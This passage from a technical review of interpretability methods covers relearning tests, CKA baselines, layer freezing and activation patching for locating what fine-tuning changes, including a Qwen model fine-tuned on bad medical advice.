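Training a fine-tuned model further on the old task also tests whether an ability survived. When pretraining had included many examples of counting "b", the fine-tuned models relearned to count "a" within 100 to 1,000 steps. When pretraining had included very few, they needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had previously learned only to count "b". The advantage was modest in this second case, even though the wrapper was easiest to find there.

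Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models that write children's stories. They trained models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. One of these models and a control not previously trained on twists both began this last stage writing twists in 12 per cent of their stories. After 30 steps, the proportion was 56 per cent for the first model and 31 per cent for the control. This suggests that much of the ability had survived, although relearning speed does not show which components preserved it.

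### A baseline that changes which layers stand out

In the study of French medical text described earlier, raw CKA and an intervention pointed to different layers. Further training changed the middle and late layers heavily with or without the next-word stage. Touchent and de la Clergerie, in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, therefore divided the difference between the two methods at each layer by the seed noise:

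$$r_\ell=\frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{with next-word stage},\ \text{without})_\ell}{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{without},\ \text{without, other seed})_\ell}$$

This ratio ranged from 5 to 44 in layers 0 to 7 and was close to 1 in the rest of the 22 layers. The results of the freezing experiments were consistent with this pattern. The table gives them in full, as average F1 on eight medical tasks over nine seeds.

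| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Without the next-word stage | 58.9 |
| With it, all layers free | 61.6 |
| With it, layers 0–7 frozen during that stage | 59.3 |
| With it, layers 8–14 frozen during that stage | 61.2 |
| With it, layers 0–7 frozen only afterwards | 61.2 |

The early and middle blocks were almost the same size, so having fewer trainable weights is unlikely on its own to explain the loss from freezing the early one. An analyst who chose layers by raw CKA would have frozen the middle block and found almost no effect. But Touchent and de la Clergerie never froze layers 15 to 21, so those layers may also be necessary, and they ran the freezing experiments only on the smaller French model.

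A second intervention gave a very different ranking. Touchent and de la Clergerie copied blocks of finished layers from the model with the next-word stage into the model without it, and trained a linear classifier on the hybrid's activations for one task. The original model with the stage scored 39.9 on this task, and the one without it scored 32.8. Copying the middle layers recovered 35 per cent of this gap, but copying the early or late layers lowered the score, by 12 and 6 per cent of the gap respectively.

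The early layers had to change during training, but copying them into another model afterwards did not help, probably because the middle and late layers had learned to use the early layers' output and the other model's later layers had not. The two experiments also used different tests of performance, which may explain some of the difference. Which layers matter depends on whether the analyst wants to know what training needed to change or what can transfer the benefit to another model.

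### Patching the layers that CKA picks out

CKA can also help choose which layer to patch. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues used LoRA to train a small Qwen model on bad medical advice, which made it recommend urgent care less often. Patching the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model's third-to-last layer, where CKA was lowest, raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations on 93 emergency prompts by 11.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 20.4). The reverse patch lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points.

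They also trained a control model on correct medical advice. Its rate of urgent-care recommendations did not change significantly after training, and the same patch did not significantly raise it. This is good evidence that the activations at the third-to-last layer carried the effect of the bad advice.

The result of patching the third-to-last layer is weaker evidence that the change originated there, because a late residual-stream patch also removes changes made by earlier layers. The only other reported patch was at the third layer, where few of fine-tuning's changes had accumulated. Patching the layers just before and after the third-to-last one would have better tested whether CKA had found the right layer.

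*Alignment is Localized* offers a little evidence against a simple link between change and causal effect. Archie Chaudhury compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then used a regression to test whether the distance each layer's activations had moved predicted the effect of patching. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so larger movements at that layer went with smaller effects. Chaudhury takes this as confirmation that layer 8 is important. The result is weak evidence either way, because the study used one pair of models and so few examples.

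A fairer test would patch layers with both large and small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* does this for the effects of system prompts. It patches the five layers with the lowest CKA, then the five with the highest, and compares how much the output changes. The same design would work for fine-tuning if the analyst patched the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks instead of the whole residual stream, and chose high-CKA and low-CKA layers from similar depths. If the analyst patched every layer, they could then calculate the rank correlation between the size of the effect and the change in CKA relative to seed noise, and repeat this for several fine-tuning runs.
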